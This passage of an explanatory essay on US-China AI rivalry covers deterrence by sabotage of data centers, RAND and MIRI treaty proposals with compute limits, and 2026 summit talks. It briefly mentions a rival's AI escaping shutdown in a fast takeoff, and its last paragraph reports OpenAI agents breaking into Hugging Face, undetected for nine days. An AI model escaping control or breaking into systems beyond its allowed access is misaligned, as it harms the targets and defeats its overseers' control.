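Press reports focused on a passage about attacks. TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes the study as saying that a state that had fallen behind could try to sabotage the leader's systems by infiltration or cyberattack, which "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". According to an article on the Bulgarian site Dir.bg, Stokes reasons that states already accept cyberattacks to some extent as falling short of war. He describes missiles and bombs as the last resort, with the greatest risk of escalation. The quotations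 read more like a list of options a government might consider than like the call to attack in TechRadar's headline.

Chinese state media took it as a threat anyway. The Global Times editorial *Military strikes on China's data centers?* called such talk "indistinguishable from terrorism" and noted that both countries have nuclear weapons. It also warned that if any country's chip plants or power grids could count as a strategic threat, no digital infrastructure would be safe. The same logic could also justify a Chinese attack, and if the United States is ahead, China has the stronger motive to strike first.

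CNAS gives both states a good reason to be patient. It argues that the first to build such AI would not automatically dominate the other, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth, weapons and influence, and might fail. It also finds that general-purpose AI is becoming a higher priority in Beijing but is less central there than in Silicon Valley. If China is mostly trying to put useful AI into factories, a preventive strike would start a war even though China was not racing to build general-purpose AI.

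RAND's Rideout strategy goes further in this direction. Frelinger and Mueller draw on developments that made the Cold War more stable. Missile submarines, for example, could ride out a surprise attack and still fire back, so neither side had much to gain by attacking first. Frelinger and Mueller want the United States to make its AI infrastructure harder to knock out and to develop ways of countering an enemy's fast-changing AI weapons. The strategy aims to keep a rival's breakthrough from becoming a disaster, rather than to win the race or slow it.

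Mazarr's proposal is similar, but the United States and China would also formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, and each would spread out and protect its own. He argues that MAIM gets the Cold War backwards, because peace then rested on each side's ability to survive a first strike. India and Pakistan set a precedent for such a promise between hostile nuclear states in 1988, when they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear facilities. Since 1992 they have exchanged lists of these facilities every January, including in years when they were close to war.

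The two RAND proposals are much safer than MAIM if superintelligence arrives gradually, as Mazarr expects. He thinks it will come in many small steps, sooner in some fields than in others, with no single moment when one state can dominate. METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled makes this less certain, though it doesn't prove him wrong. In a fast takeoff, protected data centers would help a state survive a rival's attack, but they would not stop the rival's AI from escaping and would make that AI harder to shut down from outside.

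### Agreements backed by force

States could also agree on a limit first and use force only against those who break it. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the best-known case for this in a March 2023 TIME essay, which called for a worldwide ban on large AI training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. He wrote that if a country outside the agreement built a forbidden cluster of chips, the others should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", and that nuclear-armed allies should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent such training.

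Yudkowsky meant that states should enforce his proposed ban as seriously as any other vital treaty, and the ban would bind the United States as well as its rivals. Many readers took this as a call for violence. He did mean the airstrikes literally, and the case for running even a small risk of nuclear war depends on his belief that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. A government that put the chance of that at 5 percent would probably look for something less drastic.

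Hendrycks and colleagues share his view that any agreement has to be backed by force. They expect a voluntary moratorium to fail because militaries want the capabilities it would ban and each side would suspect the other of cheating. They see MAIM as a way to make promises enforceable. The main difference is that under a treaty, states would know the limit and have accepted the penalty in advance.

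In November 2025 MIRI published a detailed draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Its authors include Abecassis, the critic who thought a recursion might be too fast for MAIM. The United States and China would lead a coalition with these main rules:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ calculations, about a twentieth of Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 of 2023. Inspectors would monitor smaller runs down to a hundredth of that.
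- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, a common AI chip from 2022, has to be in a declared building where inspectors can check its use.
- Members have to stop research that would bring superintelligence closer or make cheating easier to hide.
- If a state breaks the rules, or a state outside the agreement does what they forbid, members may take "protective actions". These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and, as a last resort, destroying them by military force.

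The limit on chips is based on how quickly a cluster could reach the training limit. An H100 can do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second, so 16 of them would need about five years, while a secret cluster of 1,600 would need only 18 days. The larger cluster would draw about two megawatts, which is much easier to hide than a gigawatt. Inspectors would therefore have to know where nearly every chip was, including those sold before the treaty.

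The research ban is harder to check than controls on chips, because ideas have no serial numbers and can be sent by email. But the treaty needs the ban, because more efficient training would weaken the limit on training runs. If training became twice as efficient every three months, a run at the legal limit would after one year achieve as much as a run 16 times larger when the treaty began. The draft relies on interviews, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence to find forbidden research, which would require monitoring many scientists.

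A threat of force would be most credible against a small state. If the United States and China both supported the treaty, a country with one secret data center and no nuclear weapons would have little hope of resisting them. If one of the two cheated, enforcement would face the same doubts as MAIM, because the other would have to threaten a nuclear power. But the state making the threat would have better evidence than under MAIM, and the cheater could hardly claim ignorance of the rules.

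MIRI's draft says the political will for such an agreement doesn't yet exist. In June 2026 the historian Niall Ferguson also saw little sign of an AI arms control agreement between the two countries. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), he described two races, one between companies and one between superpowers, neither of them meaningfully regulated.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing

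The United States and China are at least talking about AI. When Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, they told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. After another summit in September, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

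Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America noted that no written statement after the talks included this. Such an agreement would extend the two countries' 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons to the rest of their armed forces, if both sides interpret it the same way.

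Neither government announced a limit on training, a definition of a dangerous project, or a right to inspect the other's data centers. Both MAIM and a treaty would need these most.

The incident channel could still prevent a war by correcting a wrong guess about who was behind an attack, a danger that RAND's exercises revealed. If the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese company instead, Beijing might have suspected the US government. A call could have corrected that, but only after OpenAI had traced the attack to its own agents, which took nine days. Until then, an American official could truthfully have said only that he knew nothing about it.
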